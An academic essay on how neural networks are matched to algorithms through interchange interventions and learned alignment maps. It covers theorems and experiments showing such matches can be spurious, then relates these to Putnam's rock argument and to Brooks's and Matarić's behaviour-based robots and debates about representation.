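Nobody chooses the weights of a trained network so that its units line up with an algorithm's variables. A smaller example shows what can go wrong. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a network with two inputs and two hidden units that computes AND:

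$$H_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \quad H_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if the sum of its two hidden units, $H_1 + H_2$, exceeds 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the hidden units have values −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is "false". On (1, 1), they have values 0.60 and 1.28, so the output is "true". The proposed algorithm stores the two inputs in separate variables and then combines them.

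Suppose we think $H_1$ stores the first input. We run the network on (0, 1), but replace the value of $H_1$ with its value from the run on (1, 1). The algorithm would then output "true", since both stored inputs are 1. But the hidden units are 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°. The hidden layer rotates the input by 20°, so rotating it back recovers $x_1$ as the first number and $x_2$ as the second. If we swap the first number and then rotate by 20° again, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true". So the algorithm is present in the network, but not in individual units.

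*Distributed alignment search* looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher proposes an algorithm and chooses a layer and how many rotated coordinates each variable gets. The network and the algorithm stay fixed. Only the rotation changes, by the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains networks, so that swaps in the rotated coordinates have the effects the algorithm predicts. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, write the swap as follows, with slightly different symbols:

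$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ is the state to be changed, $h_{\text{source}}$ is the state from another input, and $R$ is the rotation. $D$ picks out the coordinates assigned to the variable and $I - D$ keeps the rest. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

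Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three layers on hierarchical equality, using random vectors as objects. It solved the task perfectly, even for vectors it hadn't met in training. They then tested three algorithms, all of which also solve the task perfectly. One computes both relations as intermediate steps, another computes only the first relation, and the last just stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the work to the final step. These are the scores for the first hidden layer, where guessing would get about 0.50:

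| What the algorithm stores | Best match in a search over groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the learned rotation | Best match after rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both relations | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| First relation only | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

No group of neurons fits the algorithm with both relations, but a rotation fits it perfectly. The low scores in the last row show that, even with rotations, the test can reject an algorithm whose answers are always right. The match also depends on the layer, and falls to 0.67 or less in the second hidden layer. However, the scores come from the same data used to train the rotation.

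A perfect score still doesn't establish that the network has worked out a relation by that point. A layer might merely copy $x_3$ and $x_4$ and leave the comparison for later. Swapping both copies would change the answer exactly as swapping "same" for "different" should, so the pair of copies would pass as $B_2$. To check, Geiger and colleagues trained another rotation inside the part of the state assigned to the first relation, looking for the identity of the first object. They got 0.50 or 0.51, no better than guessing, so the network seems to have kept the relation and discarded the object's identity.

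The same check had the opposite result for BERT, tested on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", and negating both sentences reverses the direction. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for negation. After rotation, it matched perfectly in the ninth layer, whereas the closest match with individual neurons scored 0.51. But the part assigned to entailment split almost perfectly (0.97 or 0.98) into parts for the two words. It stored the identities of the two words rather than the entailment relation between them, so the first successful match would have been the wrong basis for deciding what it represented.

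Results on other networks are mixed, as we would expect if the method doesn't just confirm whatever researchers propose. Grant and colleagues trained networks to output as many tokens as they had just seen. Recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one token to the next, kept a count that rose as they read tokens and fell as they output them. Small transformers that were just as accurate kept no such count and instead recomputed it from the earlier tokens at each step. Depending on the architecture, the size of the network and details of the task, the networks matched the proposed algorithms very well, only approximately, or not at all. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model, by also learning how many coordinates each variable needs instead of leaving that to a manual search.

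There is some evidence that these matches help predict behavior in new cases. Geiger and colleagues report work by Huang and colleagues in which causal variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models would behave on variants of a task, such as asking whether a price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira lies between two numbers. This supports the view that the rotated coordinates are often part of how the network itself works, unlike the shortcut circuit's operations.

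A more worrying result came from networks with random weights, which solve hierarchical equality no better than chance. Geiger and colleagues use them to check that the method can't create new behaviour out of random structure. The check is a good one for small networks, where searching for a rotation could not raise the score. But when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, the score rose because there were so many accidental mechanisms for the search to find. This suggests that a high score in a large network needs to be compared with the score from the same search on a network with random weights.

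Besides rotations, the definition allows any other one-to-one recoding, however complicated, and the shortcut circuit already needed one that isn't a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with more powerful recodings and found that the first layer no longer stood out from the later ones. They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, allowing any one-to-one recoding lets any network match any algorithm.

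## The proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm

Researchers learn almost nothing from comparing a network with an algorithm if they may use any one-to-one recoding they like, even though such a recoding loses no information. Philosophers ran into the same difficulty decades ago with much simpler objects.

### Putnam's argument and Searle's wall

Putnam set out his argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Take an automaton that has two states, A and B, and alternates between them for seven steps: ABABABA. By Putnam's reasoning, a rock implements it between 12:00 and 12:07:

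1. Changing light, gravity and other influences keep acting on the rock, so it is never in exactly the same complete physical state twice.
2. We can therefore divide the seven minutes into seven stretches and collect the rock's states in each stretch into a set, from $s_1$ to $s_7$, with no state in two sets.
3. Let "A" mean being in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and let "B" mean being in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$.
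4. The rock then goes through ABABABA.
5. Given the rock's surroundings, the laws of physics take it from the states in each stretch to those in the next. So each A brings about the B that follows it, and each B the next A.

A different automaton only needs a different grouping of physical states. Putnam's conclusion is narrower for automata with inputs and outputs, because a rock doesn't produce the required outputs. He argued that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with that input–output behaviour, however much the automata differ internally.

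John Searle made a similar point about the wall behind him, which he said was running the word processor WordStar. He argued that the wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as the program. Searle concluded that computation is something observers assign to things, not a physical property of them.

The usual reply is that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. If someone using WordStar had pressed a different key, a different letter would have appeared. The pattern in the wall matches one run of the program, and nothing about the wall makes it match the others. The mapping for the rock has the same defect, since the labels A and B don't cover any state outside the seven sets.

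This reply is right but insufficient by itself. Chalmers showed that an object can satisfy the extra demand if it contains a clock and a dial. The clock moves reliably through new states, and the dial stays at whichever of its many positions it starts in. We can assign one dial position to the run that the automaton actually makes and the other positions to the runs it would have made from other starting states. For automata with inputs, the object also needs a memory that ends up in a different state for each series of inputs. Chalmers therefore went on to require that the object have a separate part for each component of the automaton's state.

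Causal abstraction still requires each part to have the right effects. But once we allow recoding, a "part" can be any quantity we can calculate from a layer's activations, and need not be a separate piece of the network. A network whose hidden states differ for every input also has the kind of memory that Chalmers described.

### Five assumptions and a theorem

Sutter and colleagues proved that an algorithm matches a network under some alignment map (an invertible function that recodes each layer's activations into the algorithm's variables) if five assumptions hold:

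1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
3. Every possible output is reachable from every layer, so that for each output some state of the layer produces it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate of its own, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
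5. The network solves the task.

The algorithm must also solve the task, so "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network. The theorem doesn't match a network that detects the past tense to an algorithm that plays chess. Putnam's conclusion about automata with inputs and outputs had the same limit. The theorem also covers only swaps of values produced by some input or some earlier swap.

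The small network from the previous section, which compares the two inputs in each of two pairs, shows why the second assumption matters. If the inputs are 0 or 1, another algorithm also solves the task. It compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two results agree. The network's first hidden layer can't store the result of comparing the first input with the third, because (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both leave all four hidden units at 0, although the first and third inputs are equal only in the first case.

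Now add a fifth unit to that layer:

$$M = x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3 + 8x_4$$

This unit has no outgoing connections, so it never affects the output. But it has a different value, from 0 to 15, for each of the sixteen inputs, which is enough to match the network to the other algorithm.

Suppose the network is running on (1, 1, 1, 0). In the other algorithm, the first comparison gives "same" and the second "different", so the answer is "differ". On (0, 0, 1, 0), the first comparison gives "different". If we copy that result into the original run, the two comparisons agree, so the algorithm predicts "match". The alignment map must assign this mixture of two runs a state of the hidden layer, but no particular state is required. We choose one in which $H_1$ to $H_4$ are all 0, which makes the network answer "match" as predicted, and we set $M$ to 16.5, which no input produces. We can treat every other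 mixture the same way, by working out the algorithm's answer, picking a state that makes the network give it, and marking that state with an unused value of $M$ so that the map remains one-to-one.

Nobody would say that adding an idle unit had made the network compare its first input with its third.

The general proof does the same thing one layer at a time. Since the inputs are countable, a layer takes on only countably many states, even including those that result from swaps in earlier layers. Because there are uncountably many real numbers, we can recode the ordinary states so that each coordinate alone identifies the state, as $M$ does in the example. We can then look up the value of whatever variable a coordinate is supposed to stand for. A swap usually produces a combination of coordinates that no ordinary run produces, and we are still free to choose where the map sends such combinations.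 The proof sends each one to an unused state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough unused states, because uncountably many states lead to each output.

The counterfactuals in this construction are all true, so if someone performed the swaps, the network's output would change as the algorithm predicts. We can't say the same of the wall. But the algorithm's steps are carried out in choosing the map, and the network only has to turn a suitable state into an answer.

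The proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map as a form of extreme overfitting, because constructing it requires complete information about the network and its hidden states. The proof also relies on infinitely precise numbers, whereas a chip's activations have finitely many values (though a layer with hundreds of activations still has far more states than anyone could test). The third assumption can fail too, because a language model with a large vocabulary may have tokens that no hidden state makes the top choice, but such tokens seem to be rare.

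### Matching networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues tested empirically whether such maps can be found, using reversible networks as alignment maps. Every step of a reversible network can be undone, and adding layers or units makes the network more powerful. They compared these maps with the rotations used in distributed alignment search and with a search over individual neurons.

Their first task was again hierarchical equality, on a network with three hidden layers of sixteen units each. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 new ones. The apparent location of the variables depended on which maps the researchers allowed. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy for the equality relations again fell sharply in a deeper layer, here the third, which could suggest that the network keeps these relations in an accessible form only in its earlier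 layers. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer.

The most powerful maps still scored over 80% for the algorithm that computes both relations when the networks had random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since an untrained network doesn't solve the task, but the same freedom explains the result. The later layers receive whatever state the map constructs after a swap, so the map can supply an answer the network would never have produced.

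The one exception was the algorithm that only stores the identity of the first object. Its score stayed near 50%, even with reversible networks. No two of the 1.28 million inputs produced the same hidden state, so the information was still there. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those same swaps, but with the full training set the score was at most 55%, even on the training data. The researchers concluded that the map probably lacked the capacity for such a complicated function.

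The distances between hidden states suggest why it was so complicated. The closest two states in the first layer were about 0.0006 apart when the inputs agreed on both equality relations, and about 0.011 apart when they didn't, roughly twenty times as far. For the raw inputs, the second distance was only about twice the first. Training had brought the hidden states of inputs that the network should treat alike close together, but hadn't quite merged them. So when a powerful but limited map fails, we can learn something about the network, even though the theorem guarantees that an unlimited map would succeed.

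The second task used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second sentence would name the two people in the same order as the first sentence or in reverse. The algorithm answers with the second person named in the first sentence if the order is the same, and with the first person if it is reversed.

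Only the larger two of four Pythia models (31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights) learned the task. The reversible networks still matched the algorithm to all four, and the match was perfect when the weights were still random. For the two smallest models, the match was worse after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models become saturated late in training, with hidden states concentrated in a few directions, which makes it harder for a map to extract the necessary information.

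The largest model began to get the answers right only around training step 3,000. A map with eight reversible layers matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later, and linear maps improved roughly in step with the model. But of five further copies of this model, trained from different random starting points, one never learned the task. The maps failed on another, perhaps because the researchers didn't tune the maps' training.

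### Parasite features

The theorem needs very flexible maps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that using only linear maps isn't enough to avoid the problem. It starts from a thought experiment in which one neuron is added to an ordinary English language model. The neuron is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. But a rotation can make this neuron appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

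A small calculation shows how. Call the idle neuron's value $g$, and let $n$ be the state's position along a direction that the model really uses for the number of the verb. The verb is plural if $n$ is positive and singular if it is negative. Let $n$ be −0.4 for both "the man" and "the woman". When we swap one coordinate of a linear recoding, the state changes as follows:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \langle r,\; h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\rangle\, w$$

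The swap measures how much the two states differ along a reading direction $r$, then moves the base state by that amount along a writing direction $w$. Suppose both directions lie halfway between $g$ and $n$. The base state for "the man" is (−1, −0.4), and the source state for "the woman" is (1, −0.4). The swap adds 1 to each coordinate of the base state, giving (0, 0.6), and the verb becomes plural. In the opposite swap, the state for "the woman" becomes (0, −1.4) and the verb stays singular. The two original states differ only along $g$, and the swap affects the verb only through $n$, although $g$ and $n$ are unrelated when the model runs normally.

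Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. An alignment map discovers one if it uses a direction that separates inputs into two classes to push states along another direction that steers the output, and the two directions operate independently in the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that some invertible linear map can do this whenever the classes are far enough apart relative to the spread within each class. A rotation can't amplify the push, because its $r$ and $w$ have to be the same direction. It can still discover parasite features, but only under stricter conditions.

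The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, since they could also stretch two coordinates of the rotated state. With these maps, swapping a feminine subject into a sentence with a masculine one made plural verbs much more likely in a Pythia language model with a billion weights. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best of these maps shifted the relative probability of singular and plural by a factor of about 17, and the best plain rotation shifted it by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations did as well as the richer maps, with a factor of about 12, so the rotations may have been finding parasites too.

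This example wouldn't mislead anybody. The rule "feminine subjects take plural verbs" fails before any swap, because a competent model writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". Two-digit addition is more worrying because the proposed algorithm gives the right answers. It adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and uses another variable to track whether to carry a one. Suppose the model is adding 27 and 64, which requires a carry, and we copy in the carry variable from 18 plus 11, which doesn't. The answer should change from 91 to 81.

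Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded, and the swaps changed the answers as predicted in new sums. Several further checks suggest that the variable is a parasite:

- The same information about carrying could be made to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Nothing in addition calls for a carry that changes the answer by 7.
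- When the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average.
- The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one lay at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In genuine agreement between subject and verb, the two directions could be lined up.

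Together these checks are fairly convincing, but none is decisive. For example, models can partly compensate for deleted components, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the dimensions were unused. Finding a parasite also doesn't show that the model has no carry variable, because the model might store one non-linearly.

The definition also doesn't specify what it means for two directions to operate independently. Sutter and colleagues offer two conditions that they think are generally sufficient. One is that the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that moving along one direction doesn't shift the boundary that the other sets between outputs. Applying the first condition requires knowing English and assuming that the model is competent at it. For a task whose rules nobody knows in advance, a researcher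 could use only the second.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even when a network genuinely matches an algorithm, it may match others too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every possible explanation. XOR, for example, is a logical function that is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. One can compute it as "at least one but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

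The researchers followed two common strategies. One is to find a circuit (a part of the network that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself) and then interpret it. Several different circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The other is to start with candidate algorithms and look for a place in the network where each one fits. Several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit in different places.

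These networks were small enough for a full enumeration, so the result can't be due to a careless search. Non-uniqueness is a different problem from parasitic matches, since a match could be unique and still be parasitic. It may also be less serious. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers who want only to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation. But a claim that a particular hidden state represents a particular thing seems to need one, at least if the competing explanations assign different variables to that state.

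### Ruling out the bad maps

The theorem doesn't apply if only linear maps are allowed. One reason for this restriction is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can use linearly encoded information directly. The Pythia results also support the restriction, because linear maps did well roughly when the model did. Sutter and colleagues say that these results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. In some runs, however, linear maps were more accurate than the model, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. Linear maps can also still find parasites, and there is evidence that networks encode some things non-linearly, which researchers would miss if they allowed only linear maps.

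A second proposal is to test the maps on new inputs, which Geiger and colleagues think is the best way to settle these questions. This is a serious challenge to the theorem's maps. In the main experiment with Juana and Kristi, the test sentences were new but could contain names used in training. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, even their complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the complex maps still matched perfectly and the linear ones did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the trained model contributes something to the match that an untrained one doesn't.

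Parasites, however, can pass this kind of test. In one experiment in *Parasite Features*, a model read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and had to give the overall sentiment. A map learned to use the topic of the sentence, food or entertainment, to push the answer towards negative or positive. The researchers trained the map on words such as "movie", "dinner" and "excellent" and tested it on different ones, such as "concert", "banquet" and "impressive". On average, swaps between the two topics still made the intended answer 37 times more probable relative to the other. The spurious connection generalised because the directions for topic and sentiment are themselves general.

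A prediction about what the model does when nobody interferes with it might expose a parasite. Huang and colleagues (2025) make predictions of this kind about variants of a task, and these support the defence from generalisation. An idle direction has no influence on ordinary behaviour, so it should be a poor guide to the model's mistakes. If the carry variable were real, by contrast, sums in which it had the wrong value should come out wrong by ten. This test wouldn't be perfect either, because an idle direction might happen to correlate with whatever does cause the mistakes.

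The third proposal treats the simplicity of the map as evidence. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, progressively simpler maps could match it, as if the network were now computing what the map had computed before. A researcher could compare the simplest map that works for a trained network with the simplest that works for the same network with random weights. That seems better than a fixed limit on complexity, because nobody has to decide how much extra accuracy justifies another layer. But the two smallest models show that training doesn't always make matching easier, and only a very strict version of this standard would count against parasites, since the addition parasite needed only a rotation and a stretch of two dimensions.

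Some methods are less exposed to these problems than others. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, didn't train a map to make the swap of *spider* and *ant* succeed, so the theorem is no reason to doubt their result. A parasite could still arise by accident, if a direction that was active for spiders also controlled the number of legs for some unrelated reason. That becomes less plausible the more animals and questions the swaps work for.

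### Are the restrictions theories of computation?

As a claim about how transformers store information, the linear representation hypothesis is empirical, and researchers could reject it without changing their view of what computation is. But the theorem implies that if every recoding is allowed, saying that a network implements an algorithm adds almost nothing to saying that it gives the same answers as the algorithm. Researchers therefore have to specify which recodings count. If they use the hypothesis to do this, and allow only linear recodings, they make linearity part of what it means to implement an algorithm.

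That would be a strange definition for computers in general. A laptop can look up a telephone number in an address book stored as a compressed file, even though no linear recoding of the file's bits gives back the names and numbers. If linearity is the right restriction for neural networks, something about them must make it so. The most natural suggestion is that a map should do no more than the rest of the system could do in reading the state. The next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums, while the laptop has a program for decompressing files. This principle explains what is wrong with the map in the proof, which works out the algorithm's answers by itself. It also disqualifies the idle gender neuron, which nothing in the model reads. But to apply the principle, we have to know which operations the system performs on its own states, and that is a large part of what an account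 of implementation was supposed to tell us.

Simplicity raises the same issue, though less obviously. Counting the layers of a reversible network measures complexity in the kinds of steps neural networks take. Counting instructions on a chip or symbols in a formula could rank the same maps differently. Choosing a measure therefore involves a view about which steps are basic for the system.

Generalisation is the most neutral of the three, since any scientific model should predict new cases. People who disagree about whether computation requires representation could all accept the same test, but they would still have to decide which new cases are fair. New names are a fair test of the algorithm for Juana and Kristi because that algorithm depends on the order of the names, not on which names they are. If a map failed on sentences in Finnish, one researcher could conclude that the network doesn't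 implement the algorithm, and another that it implements an algorithm for English. The experiment alone can't show which of them is right, because they disagree about what the algorithm's variable is supposed to stand for.

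## Brooks's robots and intelligence without representation

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building mobile robots. He and his students had designed the parts and connections, so nobody needed a probe or an alignment map to find out how the robots worked. Brooks concluded that they worked without representations, but critics who had read the same wiring diagrams disagreed. Since both sides knew the mechanism, the dispute is about what a mechanism must contain for part of it to count as a representation.

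### Avoid, wander, explore

Most robots of the time sensed their surroundings, built an internal model of them, used the model to plan a series of actions, and acted, always in that order. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes Brooks complaining that AI researchers had retreated into specialised subproblems. He thought human-level intelligence was too poorly understood for anyone to divide it into the right pieces. He proposed starting with complete creatures that did simple things in real offices, and adding abilities one at a time.

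His best-known paper, *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), describes a robot called Allen. It consists of finite-state machines, small devices with a handful of possible states and fixed rules for switching between them. Each machine has a timer or two and can store a couple of numbers, and some can do simple arithmetic such as adding vectors. The machines send each other short messages along wires but cannot read each other's states. They form layers, each of which produces a complete behaviour. Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture.

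The *avoid* layer keeps Allen from hitting things. About once a second, a ring of sonar sensors measures the distance to the nearest object in each direction. If something is directly ahead while the robot is driving forward, one machine sends a message that stops the robot. Another machine treats each object as pushing the robot away with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up these forces. If the total is large enough, other machines turn the robot away from the objects and drive it forward. With only this layer, Allen stands still in an empty room and moves away from anyone who walks up to it.

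The *wander* layer picks a random heading every ten seconds or so. It treats the heading as a pull, adds it to the pushes from the objects, and sends the result to the machine that turns the robot. This message replaces the one from the avoid layer. Brooks called this suppression. A higher layer can also inhibit a lower one, which means blocking its output without replacing it. The avoid layer needs no changes, and would keep working if the wander layer broke down.

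Suppose, in made-up units, that the random heading pulls Allen straight ahead with a strength of 3, and a wall one metre to the left pushes it to the right with a strength of 1. An object ahead also pushes it back with a strength of 1 divided by the square of the distance in metres.

| Distance to the object ahead | Push backwards | Total forwards | Total to the right | New heading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
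| 2 m | 0.25 | 2.75 | 1 | 20° right of straight ahead |
| 1 m | 1 | 2 | 1 | 27° right |
| 0.5 m | 4 | −1 | 1 | 135° right, so diagonally backwards |

Allen veers away from the object and turns back if it gets too close, although no part of the robot plans a path around it.

When the robot is idle, the *explore* layer looks for open space and blocks wandering in the meantime, so that the robot stays where it took the measurement. The layer then replaces the random heading with a direction toward that space. The pushes from objects still affect the robot's motion, so a chair in the way can drive Allen off course. Another machine therefore estimates how the robot has moved, and the explore layer uses the estimate to correct the heading until the robot arrives.

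### What Brooks claimed

Brooks makes several claims in the paper, and a reader can accept some without the others. The most modest is that behaviour like Allen's doesn't need a central model of the world. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. If a robot can measure its distance to an obstacle whenever it needs to, it has little reason to store that distance, which may be out of date once somebody moves the obstacle. Allen is good evidence for this claim, at least for tasks in which the sensors can supply what the robot needs when it needs it.

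Brooks expected such robots to lead to much more. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh understood Brooks's challenge to be that 97% of human activity might not require concepts. In his reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), published in the same journal volume as Brooks's paper, Kirsh praises the research but objects that success with insect-like wandering is weak evidence about people.

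Brooks also claimed that representation is the wrong unit for dividing up most of an intelligent system. If engineers build perception, planning and movement as separate modules, the modules have to exchange descriptions of the world, and the engineers have to invent a format for those descriptions. Brooks divided his robots by activity instead, so that each layer connected sensing to action and depended little on the others.

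In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that the von Neumann model of computation, in which a processor works on data and instructions held in memory, had led AI to the older approach, and that intelligence in living things is completely different. If he was right, AI researchers believed in internal models partly because of the kind of computer they used. Their belief would then depend historically on a theory of computation. That might explain why they held the belief, but it wouldn't show that the belief is false.

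Brooks claimed that representations exist only in the eye or mind of an observer when he distinguished his work from connectionism, the study of networks of simple connected units. He granted that his networks resembled those of the connectionists, but connectionists tended to use uniform units and look for the right way to connect them, usually densely. The units in his networks were all different and had few connections, especially between layers. Connectionists also seemed to expect distributed representations to arise spontaneously in their networks. Brooks did not, because he thought representations were unnecessary. Other researchers presented the units of their neural networks as models of neurons. He found most of these models wildly implausible and claimed no biological significance for his own units.

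Brooks was not consistent about the boldest claim. Vincent Müller's *Is there a future for AI without representation?* collects passages in which Brooks rejects only "explicit" or "central" representations, and one in which he allows representations that are partial models of the world. In a 1990 paper, Brooks even referred to his robot Allen's "internal representation", in which each sonar return represented a repulsive force.

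### Do Allen's messages represent anything?

Kirsh points out that Brooks's robots are full of wires whose messages vary with things in their surroundings. If such covariation is enough for representation, his robots need representations too.

Most of the accounts described earlier require more than that, but one of Allen's messages, the total push, seems to provide it. The push carries information about where nearby objects are, and the machines that turn the robot use it to avoid them. It can also be wrong, because a smooth wall at an angle may deflect a sonar pulse so that no echo returns, and Allen then drives on as though the way were clear. This counts as a mistake because Allen's task is to move around without collisions. So the message appears to meet Harding's conditions of information, use and misrepresentation.

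In reply to a similar argument, Brooks said that at best one number passes from one process to another, and that nobody can interpret the number without looking at the states of both processes. He was also unhappy with the idea of mapping the whole system onto another domain and calling that an implicit representation. He was right to distrust such mappings, for much the same reason that few people believe Putnam's rock runs a program. But connecting the total push with the objects around the robot doesn't take a contrived mapping. The need to look at both processes isn't an objection either, since we also can't interpret a hidden state in a neural network without knowing what produces it and what it affects.

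Brooks added that his robots have no variables that need values, no rules to select and no choices to make. This is a good reason to deny that Allen has *symbolic* representations, which Kirsh defines as representations that can be combined and manipulated. Allen cannot combine its message about an object on the left with anything else to form the thought that the object has gone. But this does not rule out simpler kinds of representation.

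Brooks could strengthen his argument with Ramsey's demand that a representation must do more than a useful cause does. We can explain the avoid layer of his robot Allen as we would explain a mousetrap, by saying which sonar readings lead to which movements. The object constantly affects the robot through the sonar, as an engine's speed constantly affects a Watt governor, so it isn't obvious what we gain by saying that a message stands in for the object. By this standard, Allen's avoid and wander layers probably have no representations.

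The explore layer is more awkward for Brooks. While Allen detours around a chair, this layer stores the direction of a place the robot is not heading towards, along with an estimate of the robot's own movement. If the wheels slip, the estimate is wrong and the robot ends up somewhere else. A couple of stored numbers are hardly a model of the office, but they do a job the sonar isn't doing at that moment, and the natural explanation is that they keep track of a place.

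The choice between accounts of computation makes little difference here. On Piccinini's account, Allen computes because its machines have the function of transforming digital messages according to rules. If the avoid layer has no representations, it is then an example of computation without representation. Someone who holds the semantic view could reply that the layer does represent objects, or that it implements an automaton without computing, as Shagrir says of the old-style vending machine. They would still need an independent reason to choose between these replies, which would have to come from the criteria for representation.

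### Toto's map

Purely reactive robots respond quickly but do poorly on complex missions because they store no knowledge of their surroundings (Jiang and Arkin, 2015). Maja Matarić, who worked with Brooks at MIT, tried to fix this without bringing back a central model. Her robot Toto, which she described in *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (1990), also has three layers. The lowest consists of reflex-like rules that together make the robot follow walls and other boundaries. The next detects landmarks from the robot's own motion. For example, if Toto has been moving in a steady direction with something close on its right, it has probably been following a wall. The top layer links landmarks into a map.

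The map is a graph, a set of linked nodes. *Environment learning using a distributed representation* (Matarić, 1990) describes each node as a collection of finite-state machines, with all the nodes working in parallel. The nodes can compare themselves with a newly detected landmark at the same time, so Toto takes no longer to locate itself on a large map than on a small one. Toto plans a route by sending out a signal from the goal's node, which spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches the node for the robot's present position.

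Suppose the map is a ring of four landmarks, A, B, C and D, in that order. Toto is at A and its goal is C. The signal from C reaches A through both B and D, and if the way through B is shorter, Toto goes that way. If a filing cabinet now blocks the way from B to C, the map still links them, so Toto sets off through B and fails to reach C. Matarić reported in 1992 that the robot then detects the failure, updates the map and finds another route. Here, that route would go through D.

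Toto did this in a real building. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots*, a chapter on the same work, describes more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office, with a marker on the robot's base drawing its path on the floor tiles.

There is a strong case that Toto has a representation. Its map carries information about the office, and the robot uses it to choose routes. Before the update, the map was wrong about the way from B to C, and the robot's own machinery detected that something had gone wrong. Allen's avoid layer does not detect errors in this way, because each new sonar reading replaces the last. Toto's map also passes the test that disqualified the arbitrary list of rail links between four hidden states, because the links between its nodes correspond to connections between places and the planning signal travels along those links. Brooks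 wrote that Toto "has both a map, and a sense of where it is on the map".

Toto's map is about places, even though its nodes also produce behaviour. The robot has no stored picture of the office and no separate planner that consults one, and each node does its own share of the route-finding, but this only describes how the map works. Toto therefore supports Brooks's claim that robots can do without a *central* model, but counts against his claim that representations exist only for observers. By the mid-1990s, some researchers in this tradition were describing robots with many partial representations, each maintained by one subsystem for its own use.

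### Tasks the surroundings don't settle

Kirsh accepts that people do many things without much thought, and gives jigsaw puzzles as an example. Someone with a trained eye can look for the corner that distinguishes one piece from the others, without working out the whole shape of every piece. Whether a piece fits depends only on the piece and the gap, and one correct placement never spoils another. Similarly, a robot may be able to recognise every door in its building from two corners in the right arrangement, so it wouldn't need a general concept of a door.

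He thinks this works only if the surroundings contain enough clues and if a locally sensible action won't have irreversible bad effects later. Many ordinary tasks don't meet these conditions. Making tea for guests, for instance, means counting people who may be in another room and arranging the cups on the tray so they don't break on the way to the parlour. Other tasks require predicting what somebody else will do, following advice given from another point of view, or working out why the usual repair has failed. A robot that finds Coke cans by looking for a streak of red would also be little help in finding a coffee cup.

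Kirsh argues that such tasks require concepts. On his definition, an agent has the concept *red* only if it can understand that apples, paint and other things can be red, including things it has never seen. By this standard, Toto has a map but no concept of a corridor. Kirsh's examples are therefore a stronger objection to the claim that Brooks's methods will scale up to people than to the claim that robots can have simple representations or none. Kirsh also often says only that it is hard to see how a robot could do these tasks without concepts, which is a weaker claim than that it couldn't.

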